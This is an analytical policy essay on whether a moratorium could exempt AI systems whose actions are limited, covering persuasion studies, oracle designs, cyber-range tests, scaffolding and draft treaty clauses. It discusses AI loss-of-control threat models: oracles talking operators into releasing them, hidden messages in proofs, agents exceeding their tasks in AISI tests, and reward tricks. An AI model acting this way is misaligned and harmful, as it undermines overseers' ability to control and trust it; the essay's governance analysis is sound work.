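The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

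These effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on a new decision about donating.

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes a model persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and their results were compared with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart.

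The researchers also raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9 by having a version of GPT-4o pick the most promising of at least 12 drafts of each reply. They estimate that training the small model took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty. GPT-4o would remain in use under that treaty. A compute cap therefore gives little protection against persuasion at today's level, although it might prevent much more persuasive models.

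### From a changed opinion to a loss of control

Shifting people's views on a policy question by 13 points is much weaker than controlling them. Participants lost nothing by agreeing, and the most anyone gave up was a pound. An operator who connected a forbidden model to the internet would break a rule, risk their job and probably leave a record, and colleagues could object. The researchers also instructed the models to persuade, so the experiments measure ability, not whether a model would try to manipulate its operators without being told to.

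The average effect of persuasion can understate the danger when a system needs to persuade only one operator. Suppose 1,000 operators each independently have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of being talked into a forbidden action. The chance that at least one gives in during the year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The rate is invented, but the calculation shows why a system that talks to many people needs a much lower failure rate per operator than one that talks to a few. Persuasion fades within months, but that matters less when an operator can create an account or change a permission in a minute.

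An oracle's operators also differ from the public in how much they read, because they are paid to read its answers. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did not establish whether people would sit through long political conversations with an AI outside a study.

Much of the operators' protection comes from checking an oracle's answers. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people followed Claude 89% of the time when it argued for the right answer, and they became wary after recognising a wrong one. If an oracle gave excellent advice for two years on questions too hard for its operators to check, they would have no such warning before the first bad answer. They might follow that answer even if the oracle made no clever argument for it.

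### Limiting the channel to a few bits

Supporters of the action criterion can reply that if text is dangerous, a drafter should allow less of it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a mild version of this in 2026 by limiting the AI to messages of about 55 words instead of 294 and making it wait about a minute and a half before replying, as the debaters did. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, probably because it had room for fewer claims. The number per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

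But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters after coaching. At the maximum rate calculated earlier for a language model, a 55-word message can carry up to about 1,200 bits, which is plenty for an argument or a threat. A really narrow channel has to carry far fewer bits.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs for an oracle that has a reason to give helpful answers but should not manipulate its users into releasing it, even under pessimistic assumptions. One, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can carry. In the simplest case, people write a short list of answers in advance and the oracle picks one.

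Suppose chemists have 1,024 candidate compounds for a new antibiotic and ask an AI oracle which to test first. The oracle can only return a number from 1 to 1,024, so its answer carries at most 10 bits (1,024 = 2¹⁰), and it cannot add an argument or a blueprint. The worst it can do is choose the most harmful compound on the list.

The chemists can put a limit on that harm. Suppose each compound, before anyone consults the oracle, has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster that their safety tests would miss. If there are N possible answers and each is disastrous with probability p, then

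Probability that at least one answer is disastrous ≤ N × p

With 1,024 compounds, this is about one in a million. Even a hostile oracle that knew which compound to choose could not raise the risk above that. But there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 200-token messages, so N × p is far above 1 and the formula does not limit the risk.

This reasoning requires that the oracle had no part in writing the list, and that people would be safe whichever item it chose. The floodgate controller chooses between two items, but it doesn't meet the second requirement. The bits also add up. A laboratory that asked ten such questions a day would receive 3,300 bits in 33 days, as many as a 200-token email could carry. Developers can try to stop the oracle from building up a plan across answers by wiping its memory and rewarding each answer separately.

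If only one of the chemists' compounds works, testing them in random order takes about 500 experiments on average, and a good oracle reduces this to one. But the oracle cannot suggest a compound that nobody listed, explain its choice or point out that the chemists have misunderstood the disease. The laboratory that used GPT-5 to design protein mixtures could have asked it to choose from a list, but would have lost its suggestions for new ingredients. Many scientists use a general model mainly for ideas like these.

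### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

The other design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, the counterfactual oracle, can give longer answers. After it writes one, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process sets the oracle's reward by comparing the answer with what happened. When people read the answer, the reward is the same whatever it says.

If the device hides an answer with probability ε, the part of the expected reward that the oracle can influence is

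ε × (average score of answer a against outcome Y, when nobody reads a)

An answer that nobody reads cannot affect the outcome, so the oracle can raise its score only by predicting better, not by manipulating a reader.

The design is meant to prevent self-fulfilling prophecies, a problem that *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) also describes. Suppose people ask an oracle what share of a bank's customers will withdraw their savings this month. If nobody sees a forecast, 5% will. If the oracle announces that 90% will, the customers panic and 90% do. An ordinary oracle rewarded for accuracy would get the highest score for causing the panic. The counterfactual oracle would score badly for answering 90%, because it is scored only when the customers never see the forecast.

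The same work points out that people who ask about future risks usually want to know what will go wrong if nobody is warned, so that they can prevent it. A counterfactual oracle answers this question.

The oracle is much less useful for other questions. Users lose the answers that the device hides, perhaps one in 20, though *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the oracle's internal planning. Somebody must also be able to score an answer without reading it. That is easy for a share price or tomorrow's rainfall, but to score a new cancer treatment, researchers would have to read the answer, make the treatment and try it on patients. The oracle also can't predict what would happen if people followed its advice, because its predictions assume that they never saw it.

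A more basic problem for a moratorium is that the counterfactual oracle can write as much as any other language model, so it is safe only if training gave it the intended goal. If it had a different goal, its long answers would be as dangerous as any other model's. Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers limits what it can do regardless of its goal, so that design is the better model for an action criterion.

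### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a narrow channel might still be very useful. A mathematician writes a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, an AI system searches for a proof, and a small program checks every step. If people see only whether the program accepted the proof, they receive at most one bit per theorem. The AI system can withhold a proof of a true theorem, but it can't get a false theorem accepted unless something is wrong with the checking program or the software around it. Restricting a system to a short list of answers doesn't give this guarantee, because the system can always pick a bad one.

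Mathematicians usually want to read the proof, however, and a proof of 10,000 tokens could carry up to 166,000 bits. The checker confirms that the proof is valid but does not examine what else the text might convey. Another program could delete the comments and rename the variables, which would remove the easiest places to put a message, but the system could still convey one through its choice among the many ways to prove the same theorem.

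This method is also hard to extend beyond mathematics. Engineers can ask for a program together with a proof that it meets their specification, but when they run the program, it could still do something harmful that the specification didn't rule out. Most of the uses that drafters want to exempt, such as finding drugs and driving cars, depend on facts about the world that no proof can settle. Machine-checked proofs are therefore a comparable narrow channel only when people just need to know whether a precise statement is true.

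### What network access adds

An oracle has no effect until a person acts on its answers, while an agent with network access can act on other computers directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests such agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The institute then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

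In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra needed five hours, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

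The test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, so the results don't apply to the versions the public can use. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. No security staff were defending the network, so the tests don't measure how well the models would cope if staff noticed the intrusion and disconnected machines or changed passwords.

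AISI did not compare the same model with and without network access, so it did not isolate the effect of access. But a model that can only write would need a person to type every command, and that person could stop at any point. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that access alone is not enough. A rule based only on connections would have put it in the same class as GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Astra could break into the network.

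The results also weaken the case for a common way of limiting actions, in which a company connects a model to one server and has software block every command that isn't on a permitted list. The model's action space is then only as narrow as that software is secure. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network whose security design had been reviewed, and the models still found a way through it.

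An agent that breaks into a simulated network on instructions is not trying to escape control. But AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents with internet access went beyond their task in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026. A human reviewer refused the most serious attempt, and AISI found no resulting harm.

A list of permitted commands may reasonably describe what a weak model can do, but for a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, a drafter should also count the machines it could reach by breaking the rules on that list. It is safer to keep such a model physically disconnected from other networks and to limit what its operators can carry by hand between it and those networks.

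## Whether limits on action last after training

What an AI system can act on depends mostly on software and machines that people add after training and can replace within hours. The owner of a capable model can therefore connect it to new ones at any time. An exemption based on limits to what a system can act on is worth little if those limits are easy to remove.

### How a question-answering model becomes an agent

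With a general language model, a short program is enough. Suppose a shop owner wants a model to find out why her website is slow and fix it. The program goes through four steps:

1. It sends the model the goal, the available commands and a record of everything done so far, and asks for the next command.
2. The model replies with a line of text, such as a command that lists the busiest programs on the server.
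3. The program runs that command.
4. It adds the result to the record and returns to step 1, until the model replies that the website is fixed.

A model that only answers questions becomes part of an agent when a program asks it questions that contain a goal, keeps a record that works as a memory, and carries out the answers. Developers call this kind of program scaffolding.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that a user could do this to their own Scientist AI, which they designed to have no goals and no memory between questions. They would have the Scientist AI also check each question and answer, and withhold any answer that is too likely to cause harm. This helps only while the model runs with the check. A thief who copied the model, or a company that wanted an agent, could leave the check out.

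Scaffolding does not work with every model. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) connected ordinary Gemini models to video games and other virtual worlds. The smaller model completed 3.2% of the tasks and the larger one 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. The team concluded that models need special training to act in such worlds.

Newer models seem to need less help. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without retraining it, to a simulated robot arm in much the same way as the shop owner's program. It received camera images and replied with the gripper's next position. It completed 80.6% of the tasks in LIBERO, a standard set of robot-arm tests. However, the two sets of tasks are different, and GPT-6 Astra had probably learned useful skills when OpenAI trained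 it to operate computers.

The same model completed only 49.3% of the tasks when set to reason for less time. So a user can make a system much better at acting without changing the network or its connections.

### Rating moves and playing them

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues contrast a goal-directed chess program with a classifier that only estimates probabilities. Critics object that the difference can lie entirely in how the output is labeled. A developer could train a network to rate chess moves by quality, and a one-line program that always plays the highest-rated move would turn it into a chess player without changing the network.

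The objection holds for the finished network, which is a problem for the action criterion. A developer required to list a system's actions before training could truthfully write "ratings" and let customers add the line of code that plays the moves.

But how the network learned still matters. If developers train it to predict how grandmasters would rate a move, they reward accurate predictions, regardless of what happens later in the game. If they train it on the results of long sequences of its own actions, they reward anything that produces the result, including tricks like the simulated hand that blocked the camera. The second network is more likely to have learned to pursue outcomes before anyone adds scaffolding. A drafter should therefore consider what the training rewards as well as what the outputs are called.

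Relabelling also has a limit, which supports the action criterion. The extra line of code lets the new program use the network's outputs to play chess, but the program still can't do anything else, because the line doesn't give those outputs any new kind of effect.

### What agents learn in simulated worlds

If an agent burns down a village in a simulated world, its developers can reset the game. A drafter who looked only at the training run would call all such agents weakly coupled to the real world, but some of their skills may also work outside the simulation.

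DeepMind's XLand agents were an early sign of how widely such skills can transfer to new tasks. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained them on 700,000 games in three-dimensional worlds full of cubes, spheres and pyramids. The agents used no natural language and received their goals as logical formulas, such as "hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow one". The final agent scored at least some points in every new test game that a person could solve.

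In one test, the agent had to reach an upper floor in a world without a ramp, a situation that never came up in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. This may have been partly luck, and the agent failed when a task required several ramps.

About 30 minutes of extra training on each of a set of hand-made games raised the agent's score from 39% to 77% of the theoretical maximum. A new agent given the same 30 minutes scored about 9%. One game required the agent to lead another player onto a particular floor. The agent failed at first but did this consistently after the extra training. The other player was a simple program that followed the agent around, so this is far from manipulating a person, but it does show that an agent can learn to steer others without learning any language.

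All the XLand tests took place in one simulator with the same controls, so they could not show whether the skills would work anywhere else. To build SIMA 2, the SIMA Team trained a Gemini model on ten virtual worlds, including seven commercial games, and then tested it in games it had not trained on. In Minecraft it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for the previous version. Some of this success came from Gemini's existing knowledge of Minecraft, so the result doesn't isolate what the agent learned by playing.

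SIMA 2 acts through 96 keyboard keys and a mouse. People use the same controls to send emails and make bank transfers, so its action space was never limited to games. The SIMA Team did not test it on office work.

### From simulation to real robots

Tang and colleagues also trained an agent themselves. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model that anyone can download, and had it practise robot tasks only in simulation, with no human demonstrations. Its success rate on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%.

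They then connected the model to a real two-armed robot, which it had never used. It had to lift various objects by 10 centimetres and line up three blocks with a set square. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, while the original Qwen model failed in all 30. A version trained only on simulated one-armed robots succeeded in seven.

The final model also drew a simple copy of a painting on a whiteboard and chose a suitable chemical to test whether a solution was alkaline, though it had not practised any similar task. Its scores on nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision did not measurably fall, so it was still a general language model that could now also use a robot.

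Other researchers have trained more specialised robot software in simulation. *MolmoB0T* (2026) used 1.7 million simulated demonstrations in varied indoor scenes, and *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid robot. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) gave a robot arm a geometric description of the objects in front of it. *AffordSim* (2026) compared five methods on harder tasks such as pouring and hanging up a mug. None of them used real-robot data to train the software they tested:

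| Work | Task on the real robot | Success |
|---|---|---|
| *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* | Grasping objects with one arm | 87.5% |
| *MolmoB0T* | Picking up objects and placing them on a table | 79.2% |
| *Zero-HLM* | Three tasks for a humanoid | 66.7% |
| Tang and colleagues | Lifting objects and lining up blocks | 60% |
| *AffordSim*, best method | Placing, pouring and hanging | 25% |

The tasks in the table differ too much for the results to be ranked, and some of the tests were small. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* reports only 24 trials. MolmoB0T did much better than a rival (39.2%) trained on over 10,000 hours of real-world data, but its robot opened a door in only two of nine trials, partly because of hardware faults. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) found that every method it tested did 9 to 31 percentage points worse on the real robot than in simulation. Simulation results therefore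 overstate real-world performance, but the drop is often small enough that the robot is still useful.

For agents that use software, the loss may be smaller still. *Agent World Model* (2026) trained agents in 1,000 artificial environments, each with its own database and tools, and found that they could also handle environments they had not trained in. A made-up shop's database can accept the same commands as a real one, and the simulation does not have to reproduce friction or lighting. An agent that has learned to issue refunds in the made-up shop could probably issue them in a real one without more training.

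### When simulated training is broad

These results don't mean that a moratorium should forbid all training in simulation, because the danger comes from systems that learn a broad range of skills in simulation and can use them in the real world. The robot arm in *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* was trained in simulation and worked in reality, but it had learned only to handle objects.

The number of training tasks is a poor measure of breadth. XLand's 700,000 games combined a few relations, such as "near" and "holding", with objects in three colours and four shapes. Much of the variety came from rearranging the same parts, as with positions on a Go board. Three features of a training plan are more informative:

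- **The kinds of effect.** An agent that has to build, trade, fight and negotiate learns more kinds of skill than one that only stacks blocks.
- **New goals and places.** Developers who keep changing the goal and the world are training an agent to cope with whatever comes next. *Agent-World* (2026) found that agents improved as their training environments became more diverse.
- **The controls.** Skills are easier to move out of a simulation if the agent already uses a keyboard, software commands or the positions of a robot's hand.

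A Go program has none of these features, while SIMA 2 has all three. XLand's agents are in between, because they faced constantly changing goals but used controls that exist only in the simulator. Officials could check for these features in the training plan before a run began. Testing the trained agent in unfamiliar worlds would give better evidence, but the developer would already have the agent by then. A cautious drafter would deny an exemption to any plan that combined changing goals with controls that work outside the simulation.

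### Why limits on use tend to loosen

Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to lead people to give AI systems more affordances and permissions as the systems improve. The hospital system, for example, could propose changes to the operating-theatre calendar but not make them. After staff have approved 500 proposals without finding a mistake, the hour a day they spend on approvals looks wasted, and a manager might let the system make the changes itself. An army might remove a similar check because it fears that a rival's systems will react faster.

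Each step can be sensible, and a dangerous agent can result without anyone deciding to build one. The Boston laboratory that gave GPT-5 internet access halfway through its protein experiment had good reasons for doing so. Stix and colleagues add that more advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them further access.

Stix and colleagues think this process will probably lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause loss of control, or could get them on their own. Loss of control would then need only a trigger, which could be a system that pursues the wrong goal or an ordinary malfunction, so solving the problem of AI goals would not remove the danger entirely. The argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate how likely any particular scenario is. But the pressure they describe is plausible, because a system that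 needs less supervision is cheaper to run.

A company might hope to avoid the pressure by not selling a model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses models itself.

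This is right, because keeping a model internal limits who can use it without limiting what it can do. A company's engineers may give it access to code, computing clusters and the next model's training run, which are among the most dangerous affordances. Mills also attributes some of the industry's most serious safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

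### The argument for stopping before training

Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must halt training before anyone produces a dangerous model. Nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control its use as well as further training, which Scher and colleagues say "would require more invasive measures". They make the same argument about models that could do much of the work of AI research, since such a model could find more efficient training methods and so weaken any cap on computation.

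Running a model takes far less equipment than training it. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but a model with 27 billion parameters, like the one Tang and colleagues used, can run on a single data-centre chip. To enforce limits on the model's actions, officials would have to know what people were doing with a very large number of computers, and keep checking for as long as copies of the model existed.

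This is a strong argument against exempting a general model on its developer's promise to keep it disconnected. But it only works if governments stop training before dangerous models exist. According to Mills's sources, Anthropic and OpenAI already have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. If these models are dangerous to run, a moratorium that began now would need controls on use anyway.

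### What a specialist network cannot become

Supporters of the action criterion can reasonably reply that scaffolding only lets a narrow network use abilities it already has. A Go network connected to an email account could still only choose points on a board, just as the protein model could not write an email. Customers cannot remove this limit by changing the network's permissions.

A more general system could still use the network as a tool, as in OpenAI's protein experiment, where GPT-6.2 designed shapes and specialised models turned them into sequences. Connecting a Go network to a general agent makes the agent very good at Go, which is harmless, but connecting a genome model might add a much more dangerous skill. In such a case, the specialised model can keep its exemption, but the combined system should not inherit it.

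A fixed output format gives no such protection if the system is built on a general model. MolmoB0T's main version started from Molmo2-4B, a model trained on large amounts of images and text, and the researchers added a component that outputs robot movements. It can only move a robot, just as a Go network can only choose moves, but it started with far more general knowledge than a Go network. A developer could probably restore its ability to write with modest retraining. The internet-trained robot arm that the language criterion might exempt would have the same weakness.

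The effect of retraining depends on what the network has already learned. Turning a Go network into a general agent would take almost as much computation as starting from nothing, because knowledge of Go is little help in writing emails or running programs. A moratorium would cover that as a new training run. Retraining a general model takes much less. Tang and colleagues used 340 training steps to teach Qwen to control robots. For a run of that many steps, MIRI's draft would allow enough computation without approval for about 180 million tokens per step, or 1,800 practice attempts of 100,000 tokens each.

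The XLand agents needed even less compute to learn a new game. They trained for an extra half-hour on eight Google chips, which could have performed at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one five-thousandth of the draft's approval threshold. An exemption for a narrow agent should therefore end whenever somebody retrains it for a new kind of action, however small the run, although inspectors would find such a small run very hard to detect.

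## Whether a treaty could define the permitted actions

If an exemption ended when somebody retrained a network for a new kind of action, the treaty would have to define "new kind of action" precisely enough for officials to apply the term before the system existed.

### Four ways to write the rule

Drafters could put the action criterion into law as a list of permitted outputs, a list of forbidden connections, a graded scale of impact or a bounded operating environment. A robot that mixes paint to match a colour shows the difference:

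| Form of the rule | What it might require of the robot | Who would classify the robot | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted outputs | It can only dispense 0 to 50 ml of any of 12 pigments | The developer writes the list and the treaty's technical body approves it | Before training, and whenever the list changes |
| Forbidden connections | Nobody may connect it to the internet, a payment system or another AI | Whoever installs it | At installation, and at every later connection |
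| Graded impact | Its impact must be at or below a fixed level | A panel of experts | Before training, as a forecast, then again once it works |
| Bounded environment | It works only in one room, while a technician is on duty | The developer proposes the boundary and the technical body approves it | Before training, though the operator must keep to it every day |

A list of permitted outputs is the strictest way to define the permitted actions, because anything the drafters forget stays forbidden. The list has to name actual signals and where they go, such as "a number from 0 to 50, sent to pump 3", because broader categories are much easier to reinterpret. The AI Act's definition of an AI system, for example, mentions predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. If a treaty permitted predictions but forbade decisions, a one-line program could still turn a chess system's predictions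 into decisions by playing the highest-rated move.

A list of forbidden connections allows anything the drafters forget to include. For example, a list that named the internet, bank accounts and power stations would miss a printer, even if a clerk typed its pages into computers connected to all three. The list also describes connections that don't exist when training begins.

A graded scale needs the least text, since a treaty could refer to a level from E.0 to E.5 in one line, but agreeing on a system's grade would be difficult. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate environments by how long changes last, whether people can reverse them and how they affect others, so a panel would have to make three judgements before the system was built. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want industry, safety researchers and governance bodies to refine the scale first. Rival governments would probably also grade each other's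 systems more harshly than their own.

A bounded environment is the easiest limit to picture, and legislators already think in these terms. A US Senate bill that Stix and colleagues quote defines loss of control to include cases where a system "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". That is too broad for a moratorium, because it would cover a robot vacuum cleaner that rolled into the garden.

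### Tools and autonomy in European AI law

The EU already considers what a model can act on when it decides whether the model poses a systemic risk. Under Article 51 of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu), it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such a risk. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

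The European Commission must take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). One covers tests of a model's capabilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". Another covers the types of input and output data, such as biological sequences. The annex therefore includes criteria similar to both the action criterion and the language criterion. The Commission writes that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

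But Annex XIII has no cut-off for either. The European Commission makes an overall assessment, as its *Recital 111* explains, and the result is extra duties for the company. A developer under a moratorium needs to know in advance whether training is a crime. The annex also brings models under stricter rules, whereas an exemption lets them out, so a vague criterion would do more damage in an exemption. Borrowing the word "agent" would not help, because the Commission notes that EU law doesn't define it.

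The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies sign to show they are meeting the Act's duties, is more detailed. Two of its 13 affordances and other sources of risk are the level of human oversight and access to tools (including other AI systems), computing power or physical systems such as critical infrastructure. The code separately lists the ability to use tools and the ability to control physical systems as capabilities. A model trained to use a browser has the capability even if nobody has given it a browser. A training ban can prevent only the capability, while the action criterion mostly concerns access.

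The code also treats versions of a model with different tools as the same model, and generally has companies assess the risk from the most advanced and most widely used versions together. An exemption based on actions would instead judge each version separately by its own connections. Companies have to document how other software uses their model only "insofar as the Signatory is aware", which fairly acknowledges that developers often don't know. The code's list works well as a set of reminders for a company assessing its own model, but it was not meant to determine which training runs are legal.

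The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Annex XIII unchanged. It added an annex that sorts AI systems into types, so that governments can authorise organisations to test the high-risk ones. For ordinary machine learning, the new annex has separate codes for structured data, signals and audio, text, and images and video. "Agentic AI" falls under a leftover code for emerging technologies that no other code covers. The legislators evidently had no ready categories for actions, as they did for data.

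### Cars, weapons and microbes

Rules for driverless vehicles have the best-developed way of defining a bounded environment. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the set of conditions under which an automated driving feature is designed to operate. For example, a manufacturer might limit a feature to motorways in daylight when there is no snow.

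The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must make a safety case for their vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026) and show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that the system drives at least as well as a competent human (UN News, 2026). The regulation is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object. Blocking the regulation would require objections from more than a fifth of the parties.

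One proposed change to the guidance would replace the word "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". A car that drives into sudden fog has left its operational design domain without breaking any rule. What it does next is important, and usually it can slow down and stop. A treaty would need a similar instruction for an AI system that ends up outside its boundary, but an instruction to stop only works if the system obeys, and people who worry about loss of control doubt that it would.

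The comparison with a training ban fails mainly because the vehicle regulation applies only after training. A manufacturer can train any network and has to prove only that the finished car is safe. A country can also opt out of the vehicle regulation by objecting to it, and the consequences are mostly limited to its own roads. If a country opted out of the limits on a training exemption, everyone else would share the risk.

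In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, government experts agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. For example, a ship's crew might let a gun fire by itself at incoming missiles within two kilometres for the next ten minutes. These limits are concrete, and a treaty on AI could copy them for robots. However, they govern how armed forces use a weapon and don't restrict how anyone trains its software. A commander can set new limits for each mission without changing the software. A limit on area also means little for an agent on a computer network, because an agent in Boston can reach a server in Singapore as easily as one next door.

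European law on modified organisms is a closer match, because it covers making the organism as well as using it. Directive 2009/41/EC covers "contained use", which means work with genetically modified micro-organisms behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. The laboratory places the work in one of four classes, from negligible to high risk, and needs the authorities' consent before starting work in the two highest-risk classes. Directive 2001/18/EC covers deliberate release, such as planting modified maize in a field, and requires consent for each case.

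A moratorium could use this split by letting developers train certain systems inside approved barriers and requiring a separate decision before they connect those systems to anything. But biologists classify a new microbe from what they know about its parent and the added genes, often after decades of work with both, and nobody can predict a large network's abilities nearly as well from its design and data. The barriers also differ, because a laboratory can kill everything in a flask by heating it, while a copy of a network may remain on a hard drive that nobody knows about.

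### A sample clause

Permitted outputs and a bounded environment are the two forms that a developer can write down most fully before training. Combined, they give a short exemption:

> *Illustration, not from any treaty or draft:* A training run is exempt if the finished system can produce only the outputs the developer has listed and those outputs take effect only in the environment the developer has described.

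A Go program passes. It has at most 362 outputs, and they change only a stored position. Other systems are harder.

**A person copies code the system wrote into a computer that controls real equipment.** Suppose a developer trains a system to write heating programs for office buildings and tests the programs in a simulated building. A caretaker likes one, puts it on a memory stick and installs it in a real building.

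Read literally, the clause withdraws the exemption because of something a stranger did after training had finished. If the drafters count only direct effects, they exempt every system that writes programs, however dangerous, as long as a person copies the program. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would call this a mediated environment, because the program needs a human action to reach the real world. But their definition requires only that a person interpret, decide or act, so it covers even a caretaker who can't read code and does little more than copy the program.

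The amended AI Act has wording that could help. Since 2 December 2026 it has forbidden companies to sell systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. According to the regulation's preamble, this includes systems meant for other purposes if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks adequate safeguards. A treaty could likewise count every effect that a developer can reasonably foresee. The heating system would then lose its exemption, because its developer can foresee that people will install useful programs.

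Under this repair, almost every system that writes programs would fail the test, including one that writes machine-checked proofs, since a proof in Lean is also code. If the rule covers instructions for any machine, Evo 2 might fail as well, because a DNA synthesiser can follow its output. The EU could use a broad test because it bans selling and using such systems, and the preamble expressly leaves companies free to develop the underlying abilities, but a training moratorium can't leave them that freedom.

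Suppose the developer of a laboratory robot lists three outputs: moving a pipette, heating a plate and ordering a reagent. The third is a single entry, but it covers everything a chemical supplier sells. Each order also has effects outside the laboratory, because the supplier is paid and delivers the goods, and the robot may end up with materials that let it do something new.

The drafters could require a list of permitted values for each output, such as 500 named reagents with a maximum quantity of each, and have someone outside the project approve additions. Waiting for approval would slow the work. If each new ingredient that GPT-5 suggested in the Boston laboratory had taken 30 days to approve, approving six of them one after another would have taken about as long as the whole experiment.

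The list also gives limited protection, because officials who approved the reagents one by one would have examined almost none of the mixtures. A robot with 500 reagents can combine them into 124,750 pairs (500 × 499 / 2) and about 20.7 million sets of three.

A developer might train an agent for an online strategy game and list its outputs as moves and chat messages. The agent could then ask a human player for a password, even though the environment seems closed because every message stays on the game's server.

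To repair this, the clause has to treat people as outside every environment and let the agent send them only phrases from a fixed list, such as "attack the bridge" or "good game". This would restrict training on games that depend on conversation. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances, by writing freely to human opponents. A developer could not train a large successor to Cicero under the repaired clause. The agent could still mislead people through its moves, as Pluribus did with its bets, but banning that would remove most interesting games from the exemption.

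### The word "system"

The words "finished system" in the clause create a worse problem than these. A developer could train an enormous general model and add software that blocks everything except legal Go moves. The finished system would produce only listed outputs, so the general model inside it would be exempt.

The drafters would have to apply the list to the trained network, with all surrounding software removed. They also need a rule for later changes. The AI Act has one for high-risk systems, which may need a new assessment after a substantial modification. With these repairs, the clause is no longer short:

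> In the repaired illustration, a training run is exempt if
>
> 1. the trained network, without any other software, can produce only the outputs the developer has listed, within listed values;
> 2. no output is a program, or an instruction for a machine the developer has not listed;
> 3. any words that reach people come from a fixed list; and
> 4. all effects the developer can reasonably foresee stay in the environment the developer has described.
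>
> If anyone retrains the network or adds an output, a connection or a machine, the exemption lapses until the technical body approves the change.

A tumour detector would pass, and so would a weather model that produces only temperatures, pressures and winds. A driverless car could pass if the developer specified the roads it may use and its network produced only steering, braking and acceleration. The agent SIMA 2 would fail, because its key presses could operate almost any computer. A much larger version of the XLand agents would still practise for constantly changing goals, but it might pass because its controls work only in its own simulator. The drafters would need another condition to exclude it.

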